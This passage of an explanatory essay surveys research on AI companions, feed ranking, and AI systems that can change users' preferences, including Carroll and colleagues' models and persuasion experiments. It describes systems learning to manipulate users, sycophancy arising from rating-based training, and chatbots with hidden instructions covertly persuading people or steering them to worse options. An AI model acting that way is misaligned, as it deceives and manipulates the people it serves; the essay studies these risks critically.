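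Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey, taken at one point in time, can't show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. People with fewer close friends were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, but that may be because lonely people are the ones who want it. The researchers also found no sign that this companionship made up for having few friends, though someone who gained a little from a chatbot could still be worse off than someone who never felt the need for one.

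The publicity for *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, went further than the evidence. A single survey can't establish that AI companions make people lonelier, though that may be true. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) nevertheless suggests a causal link, and Stanford University (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Diyi Yang, as saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI".

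A follow-up, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing the companion example. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower wellbeing. One standard deviation more chatbot use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time in person, and one standard deviation less time in person went with about 0.15 standard deviations lower wellbeing. Multiplying these gives a difference in wellbeing of only about 0.025 standard deviations for each standard deviation of chatbot use.

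The researchers measured time in person only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots displaced friends or people turned to chatbots after losing friends. Nearly two thirds of the original participants had also dropped out. We would expect this pattern if the companion example were common, but also if people use chatbots more during lonely periods. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another year-long study, of adults in four English-speaking countries, which suggests that loneliness led people to chatbots and that using them for company may then have made them lonelier.

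Randomised trials can separate cause from correlation, but only for the factors that researchers randomise. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

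On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but also socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could have caused these changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. This finding is the most relevant to displacement, but it is a correlation too, because participants chose how long to talk.

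Even the comparison between voice and text is hard to interpret. After Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, people who used either voice were less lonely than people who used text. But the voices also made people talk for longer, and adjusting for something that the treatment changed can bias the result. OpenAI and MIT's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) is suitably cautious about cause. It also reports that emotional conversations are rare and concentrated among a small group of heavy users, so an average over all users could easily hide their experience.

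In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised how strongly a chatbot encouraged a relationship with its user. They adjusted a model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and personal. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people talked to a version once and answered questions a month later.

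At first, people found the warmer versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points out of 100, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. The warmer versions also left people sadder when conversations ended. Over the month, this sadness grew and people felt less understood by the chatbot. Four weeks of conversation had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

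People were therefore growing more attached to something that they enjoyed less and that wasn't measurably helping them. A company that trained on ratings from first conversations would overestimate how much users wanted warmth. The trial is weaker evidence about displacement, because ten minutes a day leaves plenty of time for friends.

Other trials have found benefits. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which companion chatbots reduced loneliness, including short-term work by Julian De Freitas and colleagues. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues reported a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, their symptoms had improved more than those of people on a waiting list. A short trial can't rule out the companion example, in which the app also helps at first. But Therabot's makers designed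 it to treat a problem rather than to be a friend, and a tool that helps someone recover may make it easier for her to see people.

Benefits can also be easy to miss. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomised trial of a wellbeing app for American students, distinguishes between raising wellbeing and preventing a decline. If students usually feel worse as exams approach, an app could help them while their scores stayed flat, and only a control group would show the benefit. The app also rewards its users with badges and streaks, so a product built for wellbeing can use the same methods as one built for engagement.

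### Steering a feed with a signal that barely moves

The largest test of alternative feeds found no effect on wellbeing. From September 2024 to February 2025, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. They randomly assigned participants to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed compassion and reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from reliable sources with varied politics.

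Across the five alternatives, the estimated effect on the WHO-5 score was −0.003 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly −0.04 to +0.03). *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* reports that people who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for only one week. The figure for Instagram was 0.041, which wasn't statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests (Reason, 2025). The two experiments used different questions, but Stray and colleagues would probably have detected an average improvement as large as the one from leaving Facebook. They could easily have missed an improvement half that size.

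The result doesn't show that feeds have no effect on wellbeing. The extension changed the feeds on participants' computers, where they spent an average of less than nine minutes a day on the three platforms, but not on their phones. The researchers designed four of the feeds to reduce political hostility and the fifth to improve knowledge of the news, rather than to make people happier.

The feeds reduced hostility between political sides by 0.027 standard deviations, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other side may be unpleasant to read. A company that cared only about its users' experience might have rejected feeds that were good for society.

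The lack of precision is a serious problem for a company that wants to steer by wellbeing. The same experiment detected that people spent 22 seconds less on Facebook each day. The company would therefore get clear information about time spent and almost none about wellbeing, and would tend to base its decisions on time spent.

Suppose a company tested 20 new feeds, each against its own control group, about as precisely as Stray and colleagues tested a single feed. Even if none of the feeds affected wellbeing, the best of the 20 would appear by chance to raise it by about 0.05 standard deviations, nearly as much as leaving Facebook. If the company repeated this process and adopted the winner each time, it would keep recording gains while wellbeing stayed the same.

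An experiment like this one would need about 265,000 people, 28 times as many, to reliably detect a true improvement of 0.01 standard deviations. A large platform could manage that for a few important decisions a year, but not for every small change to its ranking. And no survey could identify which of the hundred videos a user watched last week had improved her life. Surveys of wellbeing are therefore better suited to checking major changes than to ranking individual posts.

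Companies can get a quicker signal by asking whether people enjoy the platform. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a trial in which William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Americans on the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest first, and the third reduced the influence of the most prolific users and made toxic posts less likely to appear.

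The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards. After the election, people with the less extreme feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. This is good evidence that a company can make a feed less hostile without annoying its users, at least on a network whose users lean left. But enjoying Bluesky isn't the same as having a better life, just as the woman with the companion app can enjoy her evenings without being better off.

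### Recommending only what leaves people better off

A system could try to estimate the effect of each recommendation in advance. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* proposes this for apps that suggest places to go. It defines a person's net utility from an outing as the benefit of the activity minus the time and money it takes to get there, plus a random term for everything the system can't observe.

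Suppose a popular restaurant across town would give someone a benefit of 8 at a travel cost of 5, while a nearby café would give her 6 at a cost of 1. An app that ranked places by how much people liked them would recommend the restaurant, although her net utility would be 3 there and 5 at the café. The paper proposes two tests that the app could apply before suggesting anything:

- Positive utility probability: recommend an outing only if the chance that its net utility is at least zero exceeds a threshold.
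- Regret minimisation: recommend an outing only if its net utility is expected to fall short of the best alternative by no more than a set amount.

If the app is 90% sure that the restaurant will be worth the trip and the threshold is 80%, the restaurant passes the first test. But if the permitted shortfall is 1, it fails the second, because the café would be better by 2. When nothing passes, the app can stay silent and let her decide, which few engagement-based systems have any reason to do.

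The second test is stricter than the paper suggests. The paper describes it as comparing the recommendation with what the person would have chosen on her own, but the formula uses the best activity available anywhere. If someone goes to the same mediocre café every week, the formula might block a suggestion that could benefit her because it falls well short of the best place in town.

The researchers tested their approach on simulated travellers, for whom they could specify the benefits and drawbacks of each outing. A real app would have to estimate how much each person enjoyed each outing, which raises the same difficulties as measuring mood. Travel is also a favourable case, because people experience the main drawback on the same day and the app can predict much of it from a map.

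The downsides of a companion app appear later. If the app applied these tests to each evening's conversation, it would pass more easily over time, because the alternative would have fallen from 6 to 4. To avoid this, the app would have to count tonight's effect on next year's friendships against the conversation, as the travel app counts the drive across town. Nobody yet knows how large that effect is.

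## Which preferences should count if the system can change them?

A companion app that replaces a woman's friends may also change what she wants. After a year of nightly conversations, she may have lost interest in phoning anyone, and the app would then give her exactly what she asks for. She might have been horrified by this a year earlier, but the company can only ask her what she wants now.

Most methods of training AI systems assume that a person has fixed preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues, drops that assumption. In their model, a person has a "cognitive state", θ, which includes her tastes, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she judges the system's behaviour. Each state has its own reward function, R_θ. Each action the system takes can change both the world and θ.

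Each of a person's possible reward functions also scores what the system does while she is in a different state, much as she can disapprove when sober of what she enjoys when drunk. If these functions disagree about the best course of action, the designer has to decide which scores to use.

### Bob and the conspiracy feed

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into a believer who wants more. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy content, which converts him or keeps him converted, or leave him alone, which returns him to his original state. The two Bobs score these actions as follows:

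| | Shown conspiracy content | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's score | −100 | +10 |
| Converted Bob's score | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the system adds up the score Bob gives each step at the time, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Always leaving him alone earns 10 points a step, while always showing him conspiracies loses 100 points on the first step and earns 100 on every later one.

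| Steps the system plans for | Total if it leaves him alone | Total if it converts him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

A system that plans for three or more steps will therefore convert Bob. This is an influence incentive, and it doesn't require any intention to manipulate him. Bob's reactions are part of the environment, and the system finds the actions that score best in it. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to using this objective, because they count each click as the user makes it.

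One could object that if Bob really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would score the first exposure at −10,000. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores to match, and the two could keep raising their scores forever. Adding their scores also assumes that a point means the same to both, which philosophers and economists dispute.

A system can change people's preferences without persuading them. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a person works with a robot and comes to enjoy whichever job he does. At first he likes only delivering finished soups. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who enjoyed carrying onions would get 3 points of enjoyment per soup instead of 1. The robot can increase his total enjoyment by standing in front of the plates until he gives up and carries onions. He ends up happier by his own account, as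 people often do when they adapt to having fewer options.

### Scoring by the preferences he started with

The obvious remedy is to let the original Bob score every step. He gives 10 points for being left alone and −100 for seeing conspiracies. Changing his mind can't alter those scores, so the system leaves him alone.

But suppose another website has already converted Bob when the system first measures his preferences. The system will then show him conspiracy theories indefinitely. If he loses interest on his own, the best-scoring action is to convert him again, because the system still scores its actions by the preferences it measured at the start. This is reward lock-in, in which a system holds a person to the preferences it measured at one time, even when the person would otherwise change them. A therapy chatbot could do the same to a patient who starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns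 of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

Measuring preferences again every few months may not help, because if the system keeps a man convinced of conspiracy theories, he will keep asking for them. Measuring can also affect the answers. In an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), rewording a question about which of two paths people preferred significantly changed their choices, although not in the intended direction.

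*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates a sudden shift in social norms to study lock-in. A system with fixed alignment keeps pulling its users back towards the old norms. The paper proposes weakening this pull while users adapt, and letting the system learn their new values faster. This works in the simulation because the shift comes from outside. If the system had caused the shift, learning faster would bring it closer to real-time reward and give it the same incentive to convert Bob.

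The forum paper *static vs dynamic alignment* argues that an AI should follow what a person wants now instead of what she wanted during its training. That seems right when she has changed her own mind, but the system also needs some way to tell whether she has.

Judging outcomes by someone's initial preferences can also lead a system to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. In their version, the man, also called Derek, pursues poetry only if his AI assistant motivates him. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10. A system that scores every step by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

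Some people would admire Derek for sticking to his ambition, which he said he cared about more than happiness. But the system gives his later self no say, so it would do the same even if his later misery were a hundred times worse.

### Planning less far ahead

A system that plans only one or two steps ahead has no reason to convert Bob, so some researchers have suggested keeping planning horizons short. Short horizons prevent influence that takes many steps, and make influence less worthwhile when it requires a large initial sacrifice.

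Carroll and colleagues prove a matching result about long horizons, for a simplified setting in which the system can change a person once, permanently. If she would give higher scores on average after the change than she ever could without it, then a system that uses real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will change her. An initial loss only means that the system has to plan further ahead. If changing her lowered the total by 1,000 points at first and then added 10 points a day, a system that planned more than 100 days ahead would change her.

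But a short horizon can also hide the harm that influence does. In an invented example, a reader who trusts a news site scores an ordinary story at 5 and a clickbait story at 8. Reading clickbait disillusions her, so she scores the next story at 2, whatever it is. A system that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over two steps, clickbait followed by any story earns 8 + 2 = 10, while an ordinary story followed by clickbait earns 5 + 8 = 13. If the system makes a new two-step plan after every story, it always shows an ordinary story next and never shows the clickbait it planned for the second step.

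YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a system that plans over weeks may learn to addict people, which a system planning for one video could not. Whether real recommender systems have learned to do this is an open question. A company that changes the horizon to remove one kind of influence therefore has to check whether it has introduced another.

### Eight ways to keep score

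Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose preferences they use.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Appeal | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | She is the one living through it | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection |
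| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Seems to remove any reason to change her | Locks in a bad start, or sacrifices her later self |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at that step without the system | Lets her develop in her own way | Can still push her, and can't help her develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the system must leave the development of her preferences unchanged | Allows no influence | Rules out teaching, and often everything else |
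| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, with no planning ahead | Gives no credit for future gains from changing her | Chooses clickbait and does badly at long tasks |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version the designer considers correct, such as her coherent extrapolated volition | Works well if the designer chooses well | Someone has to choose, and the system may still push her away from that version |
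| ParetoUD | Those of every version she could become | No version is worse off than without the system | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward gives the strongest incentive to influence people. Even a system that plans only one step ahead earns 100 points for converting Bob, because his new preferences determine the score, and 10 for leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, since people rate a reply after reading it. They think this may help explain sycophancy.

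The table below gives the best-scoring behaviour in three of the examples. It leaves out privileged reward, which depends on the version the designer picks.

| Objective | Bob, before any conversion | Derek | Reader who trusts the news site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final reward | Convert him | Push him into poetry | News |
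| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Natural shifts reward works badly for Derek because he would have stayed ambitious without the system, so the system keeps acting on his ambition after he has lost it.

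Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid trouble in all three cases, and they do so by leaving people as they are. Carroll and colleagues then introduce Diana, who is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once energised she is glad of it and wants to be nudged whenever she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with −100 for the first nudge and +100 for later ones.

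Many people would want the trainer to get Diana moving and the feed to leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only these scores can do both. Real-time reward gets Diana off the couch but also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The two cautious objectives protect Bob but leave Diana on the couch, which might be right if she wants to rest. To treat the two cases differently, a designer has to add something the scores don't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly found that behaviour alone can't show what a person wants.

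### Giving every version a veto

ParetoUD stands for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable. A course of action is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that the system could bring about scores it at least as high as the system doing nothing. The system picks an unambiguously desirable course that it can't improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another.

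Original Bob gives being left alone a total of 30 points over three steps. A single exposure to conspiracies would reduce his total to at most 10 + 10 − 100 = −80, so he vetoes every plan that includes one. Converted Bob would prefer any of those plans to inaction, but he can't overrule the veto, so the system does nothing.

The rule does allow some influence on preferences. A language tutor could pass if a beginner and the fluent speaker she might become both preferred lessons to no lessons. But if the lessons could also leave her bored with the language and regretting the time, that version of her would have a veto too.

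Even a version of a person who never exists can veto what the system does. Suppose the system could send Bob a weekly fact-check that he would find useful. Converted Bob would probably prefer to be left alone, so he could block the fact-check even if the system never converts Bob. A more capable system can produce more versions of a person, so it has to satisfy more of them. The designer could exclude versions that only manipulation would produce, but she would then have to define manipulation, which the rule was meant to avoid.

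The designer must also decide what counts as doing nothing. For a social media feed, it could mean showing posts in chronological order, showing whatever other users like best, or having no feed at all. A policy might be acceptable when compared with one of these baselines but not another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that when no action is unambiguously good, the designer should consider whether to build the system at all.

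The system could do more if each version of a person had a weighted vote instead of a veto. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has suggested that people whose values may change should combine the values of their different selves. With equal weights, leaving Bob alone scores (10 − 100)/2 = −45 a step, and showing him conspiracies scores (−100 + 100)/2 = 0, so the system converts him. It leaves him alone only if original Bob gets more than about 65% of the weight, and the scores provide no basis for choosing that figure. *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI*, a forum draft that applies Pettigrew's idea to an AI whose own goals may change, points out that the AI would similarly have an incentive to manipulate people into changing it.

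### Limits on influence

The most direct reply to Carroll and colleagues is *Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and that AI systems can't avoid influencing the people who use them. They would have a system improve people's wellbeing while staying within limits on how it may change them. The system should:

- avoid setting a person's immediate wants against her deeper values
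- lead to a course of events that she endorses when she looks back
- change her preferences only by a limited amount and at a limited speed
- avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate
- keep more of her options open when it is less sure what she wants

The limit on how much a system may change someone's preferences depends on the baseline used to measure the change. Suppose a pupil's interest in mathematics, on a scale of 0 to 100, would stay at 30 with no teaching, reach 50 with a good human tutor, and reach 55 with a teaching app. The app moves her 25 points compared with no teaching, but only 5 compared with the tutor. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the right baseline in education. This would allow for teaching, which a baseline of no teaching would restrict.

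The limits on size and speed can't distinguish Bob from Diana, because the system might change both of them equally far and fast. The limit on false beliefs can distinguish them if the conspiracy theories are false and the trainer tells Diana the truth about exercise. It helps less when no facts are at stake, as when a feed turns someone who loved novels into someone who prefers short videos. Her own later judgment of the change doesn't help much either, since she may be glad of it by then, just as Bob would be after his conversion.

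Kanwal and Tran leave the thresholds, the measures and the standard of comparison open. They also accept that comparing a system's effects against no intervention can be wrong when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Their proposal is therefore closer to a list of decisions for designers to make openly than to a solution. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) also treats change over time as an open challenge. It describes a recent proposal by Klassen and colleagues to judge how satisfied each party is over a whole course of events, but a designer using it would still have to choose which version of a changing person to ask.

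### Preferences about what to want

People also have preferences about their own wants, which philosophers call second-order preferences. Harry Frankfurt made them central to his account of free will in 1971, with the example of an addict who wants a drug but wishes he didn't. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot directly represent such a wish, because its reward functions score only what the system does. They suggest extending the model so that people can also score the change from one reward function to another.

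This could separate Bob's case from Diana's. Suppose Diana, tired on the couch, still scores being nudged at −100 but scores becoming someone who wants to exercise at 150. The nudge then has a total score of 50, which is higher than the 10 she gives to being left alone. Bob would presumably give a large negative score to becoming a conspiracy theorist. So, based on what each of them wants beforehand, the trainer should nudge Diana and the feed should leave Bob alone.

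However, a system can change second-order preferences too. Converted Bob may be delighted that he has learned the truth and want to stay converted. If the system uses his current second-order preferences, it gains by changing those as well. If it uses his original ones, it can lock him into his original ideas about what to want. For example, someone brought up to think that doubt is sinful may want never to become a doubter, and a system that followed this wish would shield her from every argument that might have changed her mind.

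Carroll and colleagues give an example of such a conflict. A woman with health problems asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant always obeys her latest request, her first one was pointless, but if it never does, she can't change her mind. A delay would be a reasonable compromise, like the waiting periods in Allcott and colleagues' experiment.

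People who want to change may still object to some ways of changing them. A smoker may want to lose the desire to smoke but object if a chatbot lies to her about her test results. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, the chatbot manipulates the smoker even though she wants the result and may later be grateful.

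Teaching often changes learners in ways they couldn't have described in advance. Someone who takes a classical music course to learn to appreciate it doesn't yet know what she will come to value. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration. The student can't approve the result beforehand, but unlike Bob, who never had the chance to approve his feed's methods, she can approve the process. For instance, she can choose the course, know what the teacher is trying to do, hear other opinions and leave if she wants.

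Second-order preferences can therefore help separate teaching from manipulation, as long as designers ask people about methods as well as results, and ask before the system has had much influence on them. They help less with gradual changes that nobody thinks about, such as coming to prefer shorter videos, because few people have a view on whether they would want to change in that way.

### How much can systems change people in practice?

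In Bob's example, one exposure completely reverses his preferences. Real changes are usually smaller, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured their size in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and paid registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to different versions of the chatbot.

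One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and at the end some of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
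|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes towards basic income | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median length of the relevant text, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert argument may have had no effect on support for the payment.

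One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but the chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. Rarity can't explain the whole difference, though. They estimate that the covert arguments moved the people who received them by only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose earlier conversations had suggested many openings got more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but were no more persuaded.

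The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of open argument, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, an effect of 0.168 standard deviations fell to 0.101 three weeks later. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times as large as the effect of the covert arguments.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation for the persuasive strength of open conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, mainly because they supplied more information more quickly. When the researchers restricted an AI to human speed and message length, experts who had practised against it could match it. A sentence or two about basic income in a conversation about household budgets can't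 supply much information.

An AI's hidden aims can still have large effects when the conversation is about the decision itself. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about choices such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted users' preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, and more than three quarters of users still called them helpful. The secrecy in Velez and colleagues' experiment therefore probably mattered less than how briefly and rarely the chatbot argued.

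Something like Bob's conversion can happen on a smaller scale. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and people rated the ones that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative. A company that trained on such ratings would reward the conversion. However, later corrections reversed the effect, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. This is some evidence for Kanwal and Tran's limit on false beliefs.

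Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that, despite such experiments, there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world. This is only partly reassuring, because a shift as small as the covert one would be almost impossible to notice without a large randomised experiment. Velez and colleagues could barely detect the shift even with such an experiment, and they point out that effects of this size could still matter in a close election.

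The danger their experiment tested also differs from the one in Carroll and colleagues' model. The chatbot followed fixed instructions and gained nothing when a user changed her mind. A system with an incentive to influence users could learn whom to influence, when and how, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did with its simulated users. Such a system would also benefit most from making people want the product more, rather than from changing their opinions about basic income.

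Users might resist a system less when it makes them want more of what it offers than when it tries to change their politics. People whose chatbot covertly argued with them found it more biased and were less inclined to keep using it, so a company that trained for return visits would have some reason to avoid political persuasion. It would have no such reason to avoid making people want more of its product. A feed also has constant opportunities to do this, since every post it selects can influence what someone wants to see next. Some effects of X's feed seem to last even after people switch its algorithm off.

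## How do people become trapped in products they would rather be without?

A product can also keep people without changing what they want. Suppose a student dislikes TikTok, but her friends spend every lunch talking about videos they have all seen. If she deletes the app, they will carry on without her. She might pay to keep her account, and also pay to have TikTok disappear for everyone.

In a product market trap, people spend money, or time and attention, on a product because others use it, even though they would prefer that it didn't exist. Economists usually value a product by asking how much people would pay for it, or how much someone would have to pay them to give it up. That works for a toaster, because nobody is worse off when their neighbours buy one. But if each new TikTok user makes it lonelier to be without TikTok, the price people put on their accounts includes what they would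 pay to avoid being left out, so it overstates what the product is worth to them.

### What students would pay

In summer 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured both values for American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. For comparison, they also studied navigation apps such as Google Maps, since few people feel excluded when others use a map. They asked users three things about a four-week period:

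- how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account while everyone else kept theirs
- how much they would need if the researchers had also asked all participating students at their university to deactivate, in return for payment
- whether they would want all participating students, including themselves, to deactivate, and how much money they would need or give up for that

The answers could have real consequences. For the question about leaving alone, a computer would draw a sum of money for one student at each university. She would be offered that sum only if her answers showed that she would accept it. A student who would settle for $50 but demanded $90 would miss an offer she wanted if the computer drew $70, so she had no reason to exaggerate.

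For the question about everyone leaving, students first chose between deactivating everyone's accounts and changing nothing, with no money involved. The researchers then offered those who chose deactivation a random sum to leave the accounts active, raising the offer if they refused and lowering it if they accepted. The researchers used the money students turned down as the measure of what they would pay for everyone to leave. They told students that the others would receive just enough to make up for losing their accounts, so nobody had to worry about harming them.

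The table gives the average answers from Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), a late revision of the same article. A negative figure means users would pay to be rid of the app.

| Value of four weeks' use | TikTok | Instagram | Navigation apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own account, while others keep theirs | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Own account, after others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 | $41 |
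| Everyone's accounts, including their own | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |

60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have switched off everyone's accounts without being paid. On average, TikTok users placed a clearly negative value on keeping everyone's accounts active. Instagram users' answers varied so much that the margin of error is about $14 either way, so the true average could be zero or slightly positive.

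The same four economists repeat the TikTok figures in a policy paper, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), and credit them to the published article. Their October 2023 draft of that article had $59 instead of $55 and $28 instead of $24, and some news coverage still uses the older numbers. The draft excluded anyone who had taken the survey more than once, which left 291 TikTok users. The revision doesn't list that rule and has 371 users, which probably explains why the dollar amounts changed.

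### How one person can hold both valuations

Suppose the average TikTok user is a single person, and count her wellbeing as $0 if nobody uses TikTok. She would give up $24 to have everyone leave, so her wellbeing when everyone uses it, including her, is −$24. She would also need $55 to leave by herself, so being the only one without it must be $55 worse than that, or −$79. The value she puts on her account is the difference between the two:

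−24 − (−79) = 55

She can therefore demand $55 to leave by herself and offer $24 for everyone to leave without contradicting herself. Students who didn't use TikTok would give up an average of $65 to have other people's accounts deactivated, which is also roughly consistent with the −$79.

If the others had left, she would still want $39 to give up her account. That completes the picture:

| | Others use TikTok | Others don't |
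|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −$24 | $39 |
| She doesn't | −$79 | $0 |

Whatever the others do, she is better off using TikTok. If everyone reasons this way, they all end up at −$24, although they would all prefer $0. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if a whole campus agreed to leave, the agreement might not last, because each student would then have a reason to go back. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students may enjoy being among the few who know the latest trends.

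The figures are averages, so they hide disagreement between people. The "others" in the experiment were only the participating students at one university, and the rest of the world would have stayed on TikTok.

A company can also make its product seem more valuable without improving it. If TikTok lowered the value of life without an account from −$79 to −$89, the average user would demand $65 to leave instead of $55. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides the comments on its videos from people without accounts, and X hides full threads. The companion app's measured benefit also rose because the woman's evenings without it got worse.

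### How a trap begins

A product that most people dislike still has to attract its first users. *Bad Networks*, a theoretical paper by Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton, calls these users "instigators", who join because they gain visibility and status. "Resistors" dislike the platform but join once staying away becomes worse for them than joining. Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, reports that the economists compare this to a party people don't want to attend but feel they must because others are going.

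Suppose that in a group of ten friends, two love a new app. The other eight dislike it, but each will join once enough of the group is using it. Two of them need two friends on the app, two need three, two need four, and two need five. The two who love it are enough for the first pair to join, which makes four users. That is enough for the next four people to join, and then for the last two.

If only one of the friends had loved the app, nobody else would have joined. But once all ten are using it, one person leaving won't make the others leave, because each of them still has eight friends there.

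In the model, competition for likes and followers draws more people in while making users worse off, so a platform can gain by encouraging it. According to Donaldson, Instagram ran an experiment between 2019 and 2021 that hid like counts on posts, and users felt less lonely. The company then offered hidden counts as an option instead of making them the default.

Similar pressures may exist outside social media. In a separate survey of 500 Americans by Bursztyn and colleagues, 44% of people who owned a luxury brand said they would prefer a world without it. Among iPhone owners, 91% wanted Apple to release a new model every other year rather than every year. Respondents had nothing at stake when they answered, however, and wanting new iPhones less often is very different from wanting no iPhones.

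### How far to trust the students' answers

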